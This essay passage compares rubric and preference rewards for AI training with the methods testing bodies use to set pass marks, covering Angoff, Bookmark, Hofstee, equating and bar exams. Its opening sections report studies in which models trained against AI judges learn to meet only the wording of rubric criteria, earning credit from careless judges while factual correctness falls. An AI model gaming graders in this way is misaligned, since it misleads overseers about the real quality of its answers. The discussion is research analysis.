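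A minimum standard for the winner would close one of these gaps. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, kept a pair only if the chosen answer fully met the essential criteria, with at most one partial miss, and the rejected answer had a definite flaw. On three sets of questions about images, this raised a model's average score from 81.14 to 82.69. Sorting answers by whether the final result was right lowered it to 75.82. A pair of dangerous headache answers would never get into the training data, so the model wouldn't learn to prefer B, but it also wouldn't learn that B is bad.

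### Objections and replies

Critics point out that people can't list everything that could go wrong with an answer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong AI judge, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with those from before training. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% was on errors it should avoid or claims the judge should verify.

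Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage to missing criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the scores on each criterion, since regrouping the same criteria reduced the damage. Both explanations are probably right, because about two-thirds of the damage remained after regrouping. In both studies, AI models judged overall quality, and people might have weighed length and completeness differently.

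Supporters can reply that a safety rule can be useful without a complete description of quality. A rule that requires emergency advice for certain symptoms helps even if nobody has written a rule about tone, as long as other judgements cover tone. This is a good defence of using a short list of compulsory rules beside a preference model, as in Sparrow. It's a weaker defence of using a rubric as the entire reward, because training then doesn't reward anything the rubric leaves out. Developers can also improve the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in them before training, and describes another method that drops some criteria at random at each step so that the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list.

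Models can also learn to satisfy only the wording of a criterion, or a judge's careless reading of it. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that a model newly got credit for meeting, and checked whether three leading models all rejected that credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, most often accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

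That finding is a problem for rules that combine several requirements. If a developer writes "tells the patient to call 999 and gives no advice that would delay care" as one criterion, a careless judge may pass an answer that does only the first. It's safer to have the judge mark each part separately and let a program apply the rule. But separate marks create more chances for false alarms. If a judge checks 14 categories of harm and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in each, it will reject about 13% of safe answers, assuming the errors are independent.

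A rubric's total, such as the 35.9% in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, still needs a pass mark. A conjunctive rule, which requires an answer to meet every criterion, avoids a pass mark for the total, but someone must still decide how much is enough to meet each criterion. For example, it may be unclear whether an answer meets the criterion "tell the patient to get emergency care" if the advice appears after 2,165 characters. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, the AI judge from the same family as the training judge passed the trained model's answers while the independent judge failed them, up from about a quarter before training. Supporters can answer that a written criterion at least makes the disagreement visible. They can add that the physicians dealt with this one by specifying that a referral must not be buried in a long reply. Testing bodies have formal procedures for deciding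 how much is enough, though these also have problems.

Finally, experts are expensive. HealthBench needed physicians to write its criteria, while anyone can pick the answer they prefer. Rubrics that an AI wrote from a reference answer did about as well in training as rubrics the physicians wrote, which suggests that experts needn't write every criterion. But the AI-written rubrics did worse when the AI had no reference answer, so much of the expert work shifts from writing rubrics to providing reference answers.

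AI judges can cut the cost of labelling too. Franzone and colleagues checked their labels by having three more AI models repeat the work. Pairs built from the other models' labels had the same winner in 91.7% of cases and the opposite winner in 1.2%. The researchers say lawyers still need to check a sample, because AI judges can agree with one another and all be wrong about the law.

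## How testing professions set cut scores

A judge with a written criterion knows what to look for in an answer, but may not know how much of it is enough. Exam boards and licensing bodies have the same problem when they turn a test score into a pass or a fail. They usually run a standard-setting study, in which a panel of experts estimates what score a candidate who is only just good enough would get. Every version of this formal procedure depends on judgement. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing company ETS, accept that there is no "true" cut score, so even a perfect panel could not find one.

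### From purpose to decision

Suppose a health service wants to test people who answer calls to a medical advice line. It first has to decide what the result will be used for, in this case choosing who may take calls without supervision, and whether a cut score would improve that choice. Zieky and Perie point out that if passing unqualified people did no harm, the best policy would be to pass everyone.

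Next, someone has to write the performance standard, a description that might begin "recognises symptoms that need emergency care and sends the caller there without delay". *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004), a teaching guide from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, recommends that a separate committee write this description before the panel meets and that the responsible authority approve it. A vague description gives the panel little help. But if the description is very detailed and candidates pass on their total score, many who pass will lack some skill on the list.

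Zieky and Perie recommend a panel of 10 to 15 judges who know both the subject and the candidates. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek (1996) writes that some specialists want to include every group with a legitimate interest in the result, while others want only experts. Cizek's compromise is to choose people with an interest who also know the subject. For the advice line, these might be emergency doctors, experienced advisers and their supervisors.

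During training, the judges often take the test themselves. They then discuss the performance standard until they have roughly the same picture of a borderline candidate, someone who only just meets it. They focus on this candidate rather than a typical good one because the cut score has to separate the weakest person who deserves to pass from the strongest who deserves to fail.

The judges usually work in two or three rounds. In the first, each makes a private judgement. The organisers then show how the figures compare, the judges with the highest and lowest figures explain their reasons, and everyone may revise. But discussion tends to push people further in the direction they already leaned, according to a review by Fitzpatrick that Cizek summarises. Private voting and structured discussion reduce this effect.

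Between rounds, the organisers often reveal how real candidates did on each question and how many would pass at the provisional cut score. Some specialists object that this makes the standard less criterion-referenced. Zieky and Perie reply that ideas about what people should be able to do always depend partly on what people can do, since nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes. They concede a point to people who doubt that any standard can be purely absolute. But other people's results affect only the choice of the cut score. Once it is fixed, a candidate's result doesn't depend on who else takes the test.

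The panel recommends a cut score, and an authority such as a licensing board decides whether to adopt it. The authority may raise or lower the score for policy reasons. According to the Indiana Department of Education (2021), Indiana's board had approved 42 existing Praxis tests for teachers, along with their cut scores, by December 2020. Where no suitable test existed, as for teachers of Japanese, ETS agreed to write one, and a study covering several states followed.

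Zieky and Perie estimate that setting cut scores for reading and maths tests in six school grades takes 312 days of judges' time and 96 days of staff time, not counting the write-up. They also advise organisers to keep records as if someone will have to reconstruct and defend every step long after the judges have forgotten the details.

### Judging the test questions

The best-known method comes from a 1971 book chapter by William Angoff, who credited the idea to Ledyard Tucker. Each judge reads a question and estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer it correctly. Judges who find probabilities difficult can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the question right. The organisers average the judges' estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the cut score.

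Here is how that might look for a five-question version of the advice-line test:

| Question about | Mean estimate |
|---|---|
| A sudden, severe headache | 0.90 |
| Fever in a young baby | 0.75 |
| Taking two medicines together | 0.60 |
| A head injury | 0.80 |
| An unexplained rash | 0.45 |
| **Cut score** | **3.50 out of 5** |

The estimates can be added together because a candidate with a 0.90 chance of earning a point earns 0.90 points on average. The cut score is therefore the average score the panel expects borderline candidates to get.

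Nobody can score 3.5, so the authority has to round. If it requires 4, and each answer is independent of the others, a borderline candidate passes 52% of the time. A weaker candidate, whose chance on every question is 15 percentage points lower, passes 24% of the time. If the authority requires only 3, those figures rise to 85% and 60%. Rounding matters much less on a test with 100 questions. A candidate could also pass with a score of 4 after getting the headache question wrong, unless the authority requires a correct answer to that question.

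Angoff's main suggestion was a simpler method in which judges decide whether a borderline candidate would get each question right, and the number of yeses is the cut score. He put the version with probabilities in a footnote. If every judge's estimates matched the averages in the table, the yes/no version would give a cut score of 4, because only the rash question has an average below 0.5.

According to Cizek and colleagues, Impara and Plake found that judges thought the yes/no version was clearer and easier, and that each judge's ratings varied less. Chinn and Hertz also found that judges thought it was easier, but the ratings in their study varied more. The yes/no version can also distort the standard. If a borderline candidate had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, judges should answer yes every time, and only a perfect score would pass.

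Cizek gives the ratings of 13 judges who used the probability version on ten questions. In the first round, the most lenient judge's cut score was 57% and the strictest judge's was 82%. After feedback, the range narrowed to between 63% and 79%, while the panel's average rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%. With that average as the cut score, a candidate would need eight correct answers out of ten to pass.

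The narrower range makes the result look more precise than it probably is. If the judges were a random sample and worked independently, the standard error of their average would have fallen from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.3. But the judges had seen one another's ratings before the second round, so their second-round judgements weren't independent, and the smaller figure probably overstates how closely a new panel would agree.

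Impara and Plake found that even teachers who knew the test and the students were not very accurate at predicting how many borderline students would answer a question correctly. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called the method, which relies on such predictions, "fundamentally flawed" for setting achievement levels on the US national school assessment. The report's explanation was that judges can't form or keep a clear idea of a borderline candidate, but Cizek thought in 1996 that researchers had done little to test this. Zieky and Perie still include the method, but advise organisers to compare its results with real candidates' scores and to choose the cut score another way if the two don't fit.

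Two other methods also start from the questions. Leo Nedelsky's 1954 method works only for multiple-choice tests. Judges cross out the wrong options that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. If two of four options remain, the question adds 0.50 to the cut score. A question cannot add a value between 0.50 and 1, because the candidate either has at least two options left or knows the answer. Lorrie Shepard suggested that judges avoid giving a question a 1, which would explain why the method often produces lower cut scores than others.

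In Robert Ebel's 1972 method, judges sort the questions by difficulty and by relevance, from "essential" to "questionable". They then estimate what percentage of each group a borderline candidate would get right. In Cizek's example, five judges' estimates for a 100-question test average 75.26%, so a candidate needs 76 correct answers to pass. The sorting can also reveal a badly designed test, since it's hard to see why a test should include questions of questionable relevance.

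### The Bookmark method

In the Bookmark method, which Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced in 1996, judges don't have to estimate a probability for every question. The organisers use real results to rank the questions from easiest to hardest and print them in a booklet in that order. Each judge reads through the booklet and places a bookmark after the last question that a borderline candidate would probably answer correctly.

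"Likely" needs a number, which specialists call the response probability. Most studies use 0.67. The effect of this choice is easiest to see in the Rasch model, a formula that puts candidates and questions on the same scale:

P(correct) = exp(θ − b) ÷ [1 + exp(θ − b)]

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both in units called logits. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, as if the candidate were competing against the question. Solving it for ability gives

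θ = b + log[P ÷ (1 − P)]

With a response probability of 0.50, the logarithm is zero, so the cut score is the difficulty of the last question before the bookmark. With the same bookmark, a response probability of 0.67 raises the cut score by log(0.67 ÷ 0.33), or 0.71 logits.

Suppose a test has ten questions at each of five difficulties (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 logits), and the judges place their bookmarks after the questions with a difficulty of 0. A candidate exactly at the cut would average 25 out of 50 with a response probability of 0.50, but 31 out of 50 with 0.67.

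In principle, judges using a stricter meaning of "likely" would place their bookmarks earlier, and the two effects would cancel out. Cizek and colleagues leave open whether judges can apply a given response probability consistently. Specialists also disagree about which value is best. Wang preferred 0.50 for the Rasch model, while Huynh favoured 0.67 for a more complex model.

The bookmark's position is also easy to misread. On a 50-point reading test for 11-year-olds in Britain, none of the 12 judges chose a question beyond the sixth page of the booklet, yet the cut score for the lowest level came to about 15 points. A child with a 67% chance of answering the sixth question correctly also has some chance of answering each later question correctly, which raises the child's expected score.

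### Judging people or their work

Judges who know real borderline candidates don't have to imagine one. In the borderline group method, supervisors at the advice line would name trainees whose skills they consider only just adequate. The trainees take the test, and their median score becomes the cut score. If seven trainees score 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61 and 90, the cut score is 58. The trainee who scored 90 probably didn't belong in the group, and using the mean would have raised the cut score to about 62.

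The method is simple, but there may be few borderline candidates. Judges may also put people in the borderline group because they don't know them well enough to place them anywhere else. If the group's scores are spread widely, something has probably gone wrong.

In the contrasting groups method, judges classify every candidate as competent or not without knowing their test scores, and the organisers then compare the two groups' scores. Hiding the scores matters because a judge who saw the first few might compare later candidates with earlier ones, making the judgement relative instead of absolute.

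Suppose experienced advisers observe 240 trainees, who also take the full test, marked out of 100. The last two columns of this table show the mistakes that would result if the pass mark were the lowest score in each row:

| Test score | Competent | Not competent | Wrong passes | Wrong failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 4 | 36 | 96 | 0 |
| 55–59 | 12 | 28 | 60 | 4 |
| 60–64 | 24 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
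| 65–69 | 30 | 10 | 16 | 40 |
| 70–74 | 36 | 4 | 6 | 70 |
| 75–79 | 38 | 2 | 2 | 106 |

A wrong pass is the same kind of mistake as a false acceptance. Raising the pass mark reduces wrong passes but increases wrong failures, and no pass mark removes both. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 60 is the best of these pass marks because it produces the fewest mistakes, 48 in total.

They aren't equally bad on an advice line, where a wrong pass could cost a caller's life. Suppose a wrong pass is k times as bad as a wrong failure, and a share p of the people with a given score are competent. Passing all of them causes harm of k × (1 − p) per person, and failing all of them causes harm of p. Passing them is better when

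p > k ÷ (k + 1)

If a wrong pass is twice as bad as a wrong fail, people with a given score should pass only if at least 67% of them are competent. Zieky and Perie give the same figure, and 75% if a wrong pass is three times as bad. In the table, a ratio of two to one moves the pass mark to 65. A ratio of ten to one raises the required share to 91% and the pass mark to 75, so only two incompetent trainees pass but 106 competent ones fail.

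The judges provide the facts for this calculation, but someone still has to choose k. Zieky and Perie consider that choice a matter of values. For airline pilots, nearly everyone would agree that wrongly passing a candidate is worse than wrongly failing one. For a school exam, some people think that failing a weak student does more harm than good, while others think that passing one harms both the student and society.

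Zieky and Perie prefer the contrasting-groups method when organisers can get good judgements, because it has the strongest theoretical basis and lets organisers estimate both kinds of mistake. They suggest at least 100 candidates at each level. With fewer, the share judged competent may fluctuate from one score to the next, and organisers then have to fit a smooth curve to it. Both kinds of "mistake" are only disagreements between the test and the judges, who could be wrong about a trainee.

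In the Body of Work method, each judge reads everything a candidate wrote in the test and decides which performance level it shows, without seeing the score. This is closer to judging AI answers than most other methods are, because the judge reads actual work and doesn't have to predict anything.

A study usually has three stages. The judges practise on five to eight candidates' papers, then sort about 30 that cover the whole range of scores. In an example from Zieky and Perie, every judge places papers below 46 points in the "basic" level and papers from 61 to 71 in "proficient", but the judges disagree about those from 46 to 60. The cut score must lie in that range, so the organisers choose another 20 to 30 papers from it for the last stage.

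To find the exact point, they can use logistic regression, which fits a curve to the judges' decisions:

P(judged proficient) = σ(a + b × score)

Here σ is the same logistic function as before, and a and b are the values that best fit the decisions. The cut score is −a ÷ b, the score at which a paper has an even chance of being judged proficient. If a is −26.5 and b is 0.5, the cut score is 53.

In practice, the scores of work that judges place at different levels can overlap a good deal. In an illustration by Cizek and colleagues, 20 judges made 360 decisions about 40 pieces of work, and some work they rated "basic" had scores that overlapped with those of work they rated "advanced", two levels higher. The curve still gives a cut score, but the classification of work near it depends partly on luck.

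### A compromise with the failure rate

A panel can follow any of these methods carefully and still recommend a cut score that fails nearly everyone. Willem Hofstee's method guards against this by asking judges about both the standard and its consequences. Each judge gives four figures:

- the lowest acceptable cut score, even if everyone failed
- the highest acceptable cut score, even if everyone passed
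- the lowest acceptable failure rate
- the highest acceptable failure rate

The organisers average the judges' answers. Suppose the averages for the advice-line test are cut scores of 60 and 75 and failure rates of 5% and 30%. The organisers draw a straight line on a graph of cut scores against failure rates, from a cut score of 75 with 5% failing to 60 with 30% failing. They then add a curve showing how many candidates would fail at each cut score. The recommended cut score is where the line and the curve cross.

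If 10% of candidates would fail with a cut score of 60, 20% with 66 and 45% with 75, the lines cross at 66. That cut score is within the judges' acceptable range, and 20% of candidates fail. But the method doesn't always produce an answer. If 40% of candidates scored below 60, more would fail than the judges would tolerate, even with the lowest cut score they consider acceptable, and the lines wouldn't cross.

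The result is partly norm-referenced, because a weaker group of candidates would have lowered the cut score. In the example, if 30% of candidates had scored below 60, the cut score would have been 60 instead of 66. This might be a sensible response to a school exam that turned out harder than expected. It is harder to defend for a licence, since a caller with a bleed on the brain needs the same advice however weak that year's trainees were. Under the 1999 edition of the testing profession's rules, which Cizek and colleagues quote, the cut score for a professional credential should depend on the knowledge and skills the work requires, and should not be adjusted to control how many people pass.

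### What makes a cut score defensible

Nobody can check a cut score against the right answer, so specialists look for evidence that the panel chose a reasonable score. They usually group this evidence as procedural, internal or external, using categories that the measurement specialist Michael Kane proposed. Cizek and colleagues list what belongs in each category.

Procedural evidence concerns how the organisers ran the study. They should have stated its purpose in advance, chosen suitable judges, trained them properly and documented what happened. They also survey the judges, typically after training and again at the end, to check whether the judges understood the task and have confidence in the result.

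Some authorities also ask a specialist to observe their workshops. One observer reported to the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction that its workshop had produced valid and reliable recommendations, unless the judges' own evaluations indicated otherwise. The observer was also a technical adviser to the department, which helped in checking whether the organisers had followed their plan but makes the report less independent.

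Internal evidence concerns the consistency of the judges' estimates. Specialists check how closely the judges agree and how precise the panel's average is. They also check whether each judge's estimates fit the real difficulty of the questions. A judge who thinks borderline candidates will do best on the questions that most people get wrong has probably misunderstood either the candidates or the task.

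External evidence comes from outside the study. If 72% of a state's pupils score as proficient on its reading test but only 39% do on a national test of similar content, at least one of the cut scores should be reviewed. Organisers can also repeat the study with a new panel or a different method. Critics call cut scores arbitrary partly because different methods often give different ones and there is no way to prove which is wrong. Cizek and colleagues point out that agreement between two methods shows precision, not accuracy, because both could be wrong in the same way.

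Procedural evidence is the easiest kind to produce but also the weakest, because a panel can follow every rule and still misjudge what callers need. For the advice line, the most useful external evidence would be whether advisers who barely passed went on to give safe advice. This is hard to collect, partly because people who failed are not allowed to take calls.

The profession's main rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published jointly since 1966. The 1999 edition, as Cizek and colleagues quote it, requires no single method for setting cut scores, but it lists what testing organisations should be able to show. They should describe the judges' qualifications and training, how closely the judges agreed, and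 whether the judges decided independently. They should explain why they chose the cut score and, where feasible, base it on good data linking test scores to relevant outcomes. They should also report the measurement error near each cut score and estimate how many candidates would get the same result if they took the test twice.

The latest edition dates from 2014. In June 2024, the three organisations appointed a committee to revise it, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024).

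### Candidates near the cut

Measurement error matters most near the cut score, where a point or two changes the result. Morgan (2010), in *Best Practices for Setting Placement Cut Scores in Postsecondary Education*, gives the example of a student who scores 70 on a test with a standard error of measurement of 3 points. If she took the test many times without learning anything new, about 68% of her scores would fall between 67 and 73, and 95% between 64 and 76.

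Suppose the cut score is 72 and Abbie's true score, her average over all those attempts, is 70. She doesn't meet the standard, but she would still pass about 25% of the time. If she took the test twice, her chance of getting the same result both times would be about 62%. For a candidate whose true score was exactly 72, that chance would be only 50%.

Retakes make wrong passes more likely. If the errors are independent, three attempts raise Abbie's chance of passing at least once from 25% to 58%. Best-of-N selection makes wrong passes more likely in the same way.

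An authority can move the cut score to allow for measurement error, but the direction depends on which mistake it considers worse:

| Cut score | Chance of passing with a true score of 72 | Chance of passing with a true score of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 84% | 50% |
| 72 | 50% | 16% |
| 75 | 16% | 2% |

If the performance standard corresponds to 72, lowering the cut score to 69 makes people who only just meet the standard less likely to fail. The health service would probably prefer 75, because it almost eliminates wrong passes among people three points below the standard, but most candidates who only just meet the standard would then fail. A longer test would reduce both kinds of mistake, since lucky and unlucky answers would be more likely to balance out.

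Testers can also use other evidence. Morgan cites a rule in the joint Standards that a decision with a major effect on a student should not rest on a single test score. A college could look at Abbie's school grades or written work before deciding which course she should take.

### Keeping the standard when the questions change

Testing organisations have to change their questions regularly so that candidates don't learn them in advance. A new version, or form, of a test may be slightly harder or easier than the last, so the same score can represent a different level of skill. Equating is the statistical method that adjusts for these differences in difficulty. Zieky and Perie explain that a panel can set a cut score on one form, and the organisation can then use equating to apply it to another form that measures the same abilities.

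In the simplest case, two large groups of similar ability each take one form. Because the groups are similar, any difference in their results must come mainly from the forms. One common method, linear equating, matches scores that lie the same number of standard deviations from the mean:

new cut score = new mean + (new SD ÷ old SD) × (old cut score − old mean)

Suppose the advice-line test has a cut score of 75. The old form has a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new one has a mean of 61 and a standard deviation of 8. The old cut score is one standard deviation above the mean, so the new cut score is 61 + 8, or 69. If the health service kept the cut score at 75, passing the new form would be as hard as scoring 82.5 on the old one.

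Testing professions adjust the cut score for each test form to keep the standard the same. Passing the same percentage of candidates on each form would be simpler but norm-referenced, so in a strong year some trainees who met the standard would fail.

When the groups may differ in ability, the organisation needs another way to link the two forms, such as anchor questions that appear in both. If the second group does equally well on the anchor questions but worse on the rest, the new form is probably harder. If it does worse on both, the group is probably weaker. Equating relies on candidates' results, so nobody has to judge how much harder one test is than another, which the examiners in Ofqual's 2025 study found difficult.

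A mistake in the original cut score carries over to every later form of the test and does not show up in the statistics, as with an anchor that is too weak.

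## The dispute over whether cut scores are arbitrary

Calling a cut score a mistake implies that some other score would have been right. In 1978 the education researcher Gene Glass argued that there is no right score. According to Shepard's summary, Glass reviewed the methods then in use and concluded that all of them were arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises.

Glass argued that skill comes in degrees, with no natural gap between competent and incompetent test-takers, so a panel has to choose the boundary itself. In Angoff's method, the boundary depends on how each judge pictures a borderline candidate, and judges picture different people. Other methods start from a perfect score and allow for a few mistakes. Glass called this "counting backwards from 100", and a panel has no way of discovering how far back to count. The methods also produce conflicting standards. Glass thought educators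 should stop setting such standards and ask only whether results were getting better or worse, a position close to that of people who now think comparisons are enough for AI.

### Reasoned but not discovered

James Popham replied that "arbitrary" has two meanings. A cut score is arbitrary in the sense that somebody has to decide it, but the decision needn't be thoughtless. A court that sentences a robber to six years in prison chooses that number rather than discovering it, but it can give reasons, and a higher court can judge them. According to Shepard, this became the most widely adopted answer to Glass, but she doesn't think it refutes him, because even careful judges can't make a cut score trustworthy for people who score close to it.

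Popham, Ronald Hambleton and Michael Scriven also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. If a health service has to decide who may answer calls tomorrow, a sound test with a debatable pass mark will probably serve callers better than a supervisor's hunch. They thought having to pass a test might also make people study, which could raise quality even if hardly anyone failed. Shepard finds this compelling only if the test is valid for the decision, someone will make a pass/fail decision anyway, and the benefits outweigh the harm to people who fall below the pass mark.

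Even if competence comes in degrees and no single cut score is uniquely right, a cut score can still be plainly wrong. A British learner fails the driving test with a sixteenth driving fault, although nobody thinks that one fault turns a safe driver into a dangerous one. A limit of zero or 150 faults would still be absurd, and a panel can use such clear cases to narrow the choice. Glass's argument is also weaker for requirements that a candidate either meets or doesn't. Shepard doubts that mastery is ever all-or-nothing outside very small domains, such as single-digit addition, but a requirement like "tells the patient to call 999" is about as small as that.

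More usefully, she suggests asking what the cut score is for. A licensing body has to say yes or no to each person, but someone evaluating a school or a national curriculum does not have to and can learn more from the whole spread of scores than from the share above a line. On this view Glass, who began his work under a grant about interpreting large-scale assessments, was largely right about those assessments and less so about licences.

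### Different methods, different pass marks

Livingston and Zieky (1983), in *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods*, tested how much the choice of method matters, using reading and maths tests in eight schools. They applied the borderline group and contrasting groups methods, which rest on judgements about real students, in all eight. They compared the results with those of Nedelsky's method in four schools and Angoff's in the other four, both of which rest on judgements about the questions.

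The two methods based on students gave similar pass marks when teachers classified about equal numbers as masters and non-masters of the subject. When the numbers were unequal, the contrasting groups method gave different results. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose masters average 70 on a test and non-masters 50, with scores in both groups following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The method puts the cut score where a student is equally likely to belong to either group:

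cut score = 60 − 5 × log(masters ÷ non-masters)

| Masters for every non-master | Cut score |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 65.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 60 |
| 3 to 1 | 54.5 |

Where most students are competent, even one with a fairly low score probably is too, so the pass mark falls. A student with 58 would therefore pass or fail depending on how many classmates were competent, even though the teachers applied the same idea of competence in each school. The borderline group method, however, would set the pass mark at about 60 in all three schools if their borderline students scored about 60.

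The Nedelsky and Angoff methods gave inconsistent results from school to school, and pass marks were higher in schools with stronger students. Judges were probably picturing a borderline student from their own classrooms. That would raise the pass mark in a strong school, whereas the contrasting groups method in the example lowers it. Livingston and Zieky recommend using methods based on the scores of actual test takers whenever possible.

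These results partly support Glass, because the four methods can't all be measuring one hidden boundary. But the differences weren't random. An organiser who knows that judges adjust to their own students can recruit a panel from many schools, and one who knows that the contrasting groups method is affected by the mix of students can correct for it, but neither correction establishes which pass mark is right.

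### The American national assessment

The longest public dispute over cut scores concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils and reports results for the country and its states, not for individuals. Since the early 1990s, its governing board has sorted the results into levels called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Newspapers often take "Proficient" to mean "at grade level", but the board's standard is higher.

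Shepard and Robert Glaser both helped write the National Academy of Education's 1993 report against the Angoff method. Glaser had made criterion-referenced measurement famous and was now criticising its best-known application. In 1999 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the national academies of science, largely agreed with the report. It found that the judges' task was too difficult and confusing, that their judgements about different types of question were inconsistent, and that some results were unreasonable. Hambleton and other specialists published a rebuttal.

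A third review, published by the national academies in 2017, was more favorable. It found that the board had followed the accepted practice of the time when it set the levels in 1992, and argued that the levels had gained meaning through long use because people had learned to use them to follow trends. It called for new checks on whether the cut scores, the questions and the written descriptions of each level still matched. Under federal law, the levels remain on a trial basis until the official in charge of education statistics finds them "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public". The review recommended ending that trial status only after the new checks, and official results published since the review have still carried a warning to interpret the levels with caution.

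Long use is an odd defence of an absolute standard, because it would equally support a cut score ten points higher if the board had kept that one for 25 years. It instead supports using the levels to see whether pupils are improving, as Glass had recommended, but the average score can show that without any levels.

### How bar examiners ranked essays

Licensing lawyers is a harder case for Glass, because somebody has to decide who may practise law. Most American states used the Uniform Bar Examination, which combines 200 multiple-choice questions with written answers. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) produces it, and each state or territory chooses its own pass mark. In July 2026, ten of these states and territories replaced it with the NextGen bar exam.

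Graders of the old exam don't judge essays against a fixed standard. Foster and Gutowski (2026), in *Breaking the Cycle*, describe how NCBE trains them to rank a state's papers from best (six) to worst (one) by comparing them with one another. NCBE then converts the grades so that they have the same mean and spread as that state's multiple-choice scores:

scaled score = multiple-choice mean + (multiple-choice SD ÷ essay SD) × (grade − mean grade)

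If a state's multiple-choice scores have a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 15, and its essay grades have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, an essay graded 4.5 is worth 155.

Foster and Gutowski object that a candidate's result then depends on who else takes the exam. The same essay would probably get a different grade in Texas than in New Mexico. Texas has more than 3,000 candidates a year from many law schools, while New Mexico has one law school and had 196 candidates in July 2024. They argue that minimum competence can't vary in this way.

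The scaling partly addresses this objection. Like comparisons between answers to one prompt, essay grades within one state show only who wrote better than whom. The multiple-choice test supplies a common reference point. NCBE equates that test from one sitting to the next, so a stronger group gets a higher mean, and the scaling raises its essay scores accordingly. This partly offsets the disadvantage to candidates who rank lower because they are graded against stronger competition.

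The correction works only if a group that is good at multiple-choice questions is equally good at writing. Suppose a second state has the same multiple-choice results, but its candidates write so much better that the essay graded 4.5 in the first state is average there. It gets 3.5 and is worth 140, 15 points less than in the first state. If every candidate in a state learned to write better and nothing else changed, their essay scores as a group wouldn't rise. Foster and Gutowski point out that the two parts test different skills, and that this is presumably why the exam has both.

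A bell-shaped spread of scores doesn't fix a failure rate, so they are less convincing when they say it implies an exam built to fail a certain share of candidates. In July 2026, Alabama and Utah both used the old exam with a pass mark of 260, but 52% of candidates passed in Alabama and 89% in Utah.

The new exam drops both practices. Two graders mark each written answer separately against a rubric, and a candidate gets a single score on a scale from 500 to 750. That score no longer depends on how well other candidates write, but it does depend on how graders interpret the rubric. NCBE (2026) describes a trial in January 2026 in which 140 graders marked more than 64,000 answers. The two graders agreed closely enough on 97% of drafting tasks, but on only 77% of the longer performance tasks, down from 95% in an earlier trial. Teams that met regularly to discuss their marking did better. One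 grader applied criteria that didn't match the rubric, and agreement on four questions fell to between 47% and 56% before the second marking exposed the problem.

### A pass mark for the new exam

In May 2025, NCBE and an outside research organisation brought together 84 judges, lawyers, law teachers and bar officials from 40 jurisdictions. According to Schwartz (2025), who runs NCBE's psychometrics department, more than two-thirds had been licensed for at least 16 years. They worked from a trial version of the exam that more than 2,000 recent candidates had taken in October 2024.

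The panel first had to describe a minimally qualified candidate. Smith (2025), NCBE's chief product officer, writes that people tended to start by imagining an ideal lawyer, and the organisers had to redirect them to what protects the public. The panel's final description was of someone who can give "minimally safe and competent legal services" and handle routine, uncontested matters with little supervision. The panel thought this person would still need supervision when writing to courts, judging the strength of a case or handling sensitive conversations with clients. A law licence doesn't require a new lawyer to have a supervisor, so the description doesn't settle whether such a person is safe to practise alone.

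The panel used two rounds of Angoff's method for the multiple-choice questions. For written work, each member read real answers without seeing their scores and picked two that only just deserved to pass. If graders had given those answers a 3 and a 4, the threshold fell between those scores. On the last day, the panel used Hofstee's method to check that the resulting failure rate would be reasonable. Schwartz reports that the three methods "converged closely" but doesn't give the cut score from any of them.

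The omission of the workshop's figures matters because the workshop panel's view was only part of the evidence. NCBE had also compared people's scores on the old exam with their scores on the trial version and estimated how many would pass at various pass marks. An advisory panel, made up of a steering committee and NCBE's board, considered all of this and endorsed a range of 610 to 620. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) matches that range point for point to the pass marks already in use on the old exam, from 260 (now 610) to 270 (now 620). Without the workshop's figures, outsiders can't tell whether the workshop panel arrived at the range independently or whether the old pass marks largely determined it.

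Two legal scholars made this complaint when NCBE announced the range. In ABA Journal's *NCBE offers scoring range on new bar exam*, Joan Howarth welcomed the study as perhaps the first serious national attempt to set a standard, since earlier pass rates often owed more to "intuition, protectionist politics and tradition". But she and Deborah Jones Merritt pointed out that NCBE hadn't published a detailed report like those California and Oregon had issued for their own exams. Merritt also wanted to know how the advisory panel had weighed protecting clients from bad lawyers against having enough lawyers. Smith replied that the panel had considered all the evidence together, including the range mapped from the old exam, and had helped states interpret it in light of their own policies.

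Foster and Gutowski object to using the old exam at all. They argue that if the new exam tests different and better skills, old scores should be irrelevant, and matching the two exams will reproduce the old results under a new number. NCBE can reply that a candidate's chances shouldn't jump from one year to the next just because the exam has changed. That is a good reason for a smooth transition, but if Howarth is right about where the old pass marks came from, the mapping carries their history into the new exam.

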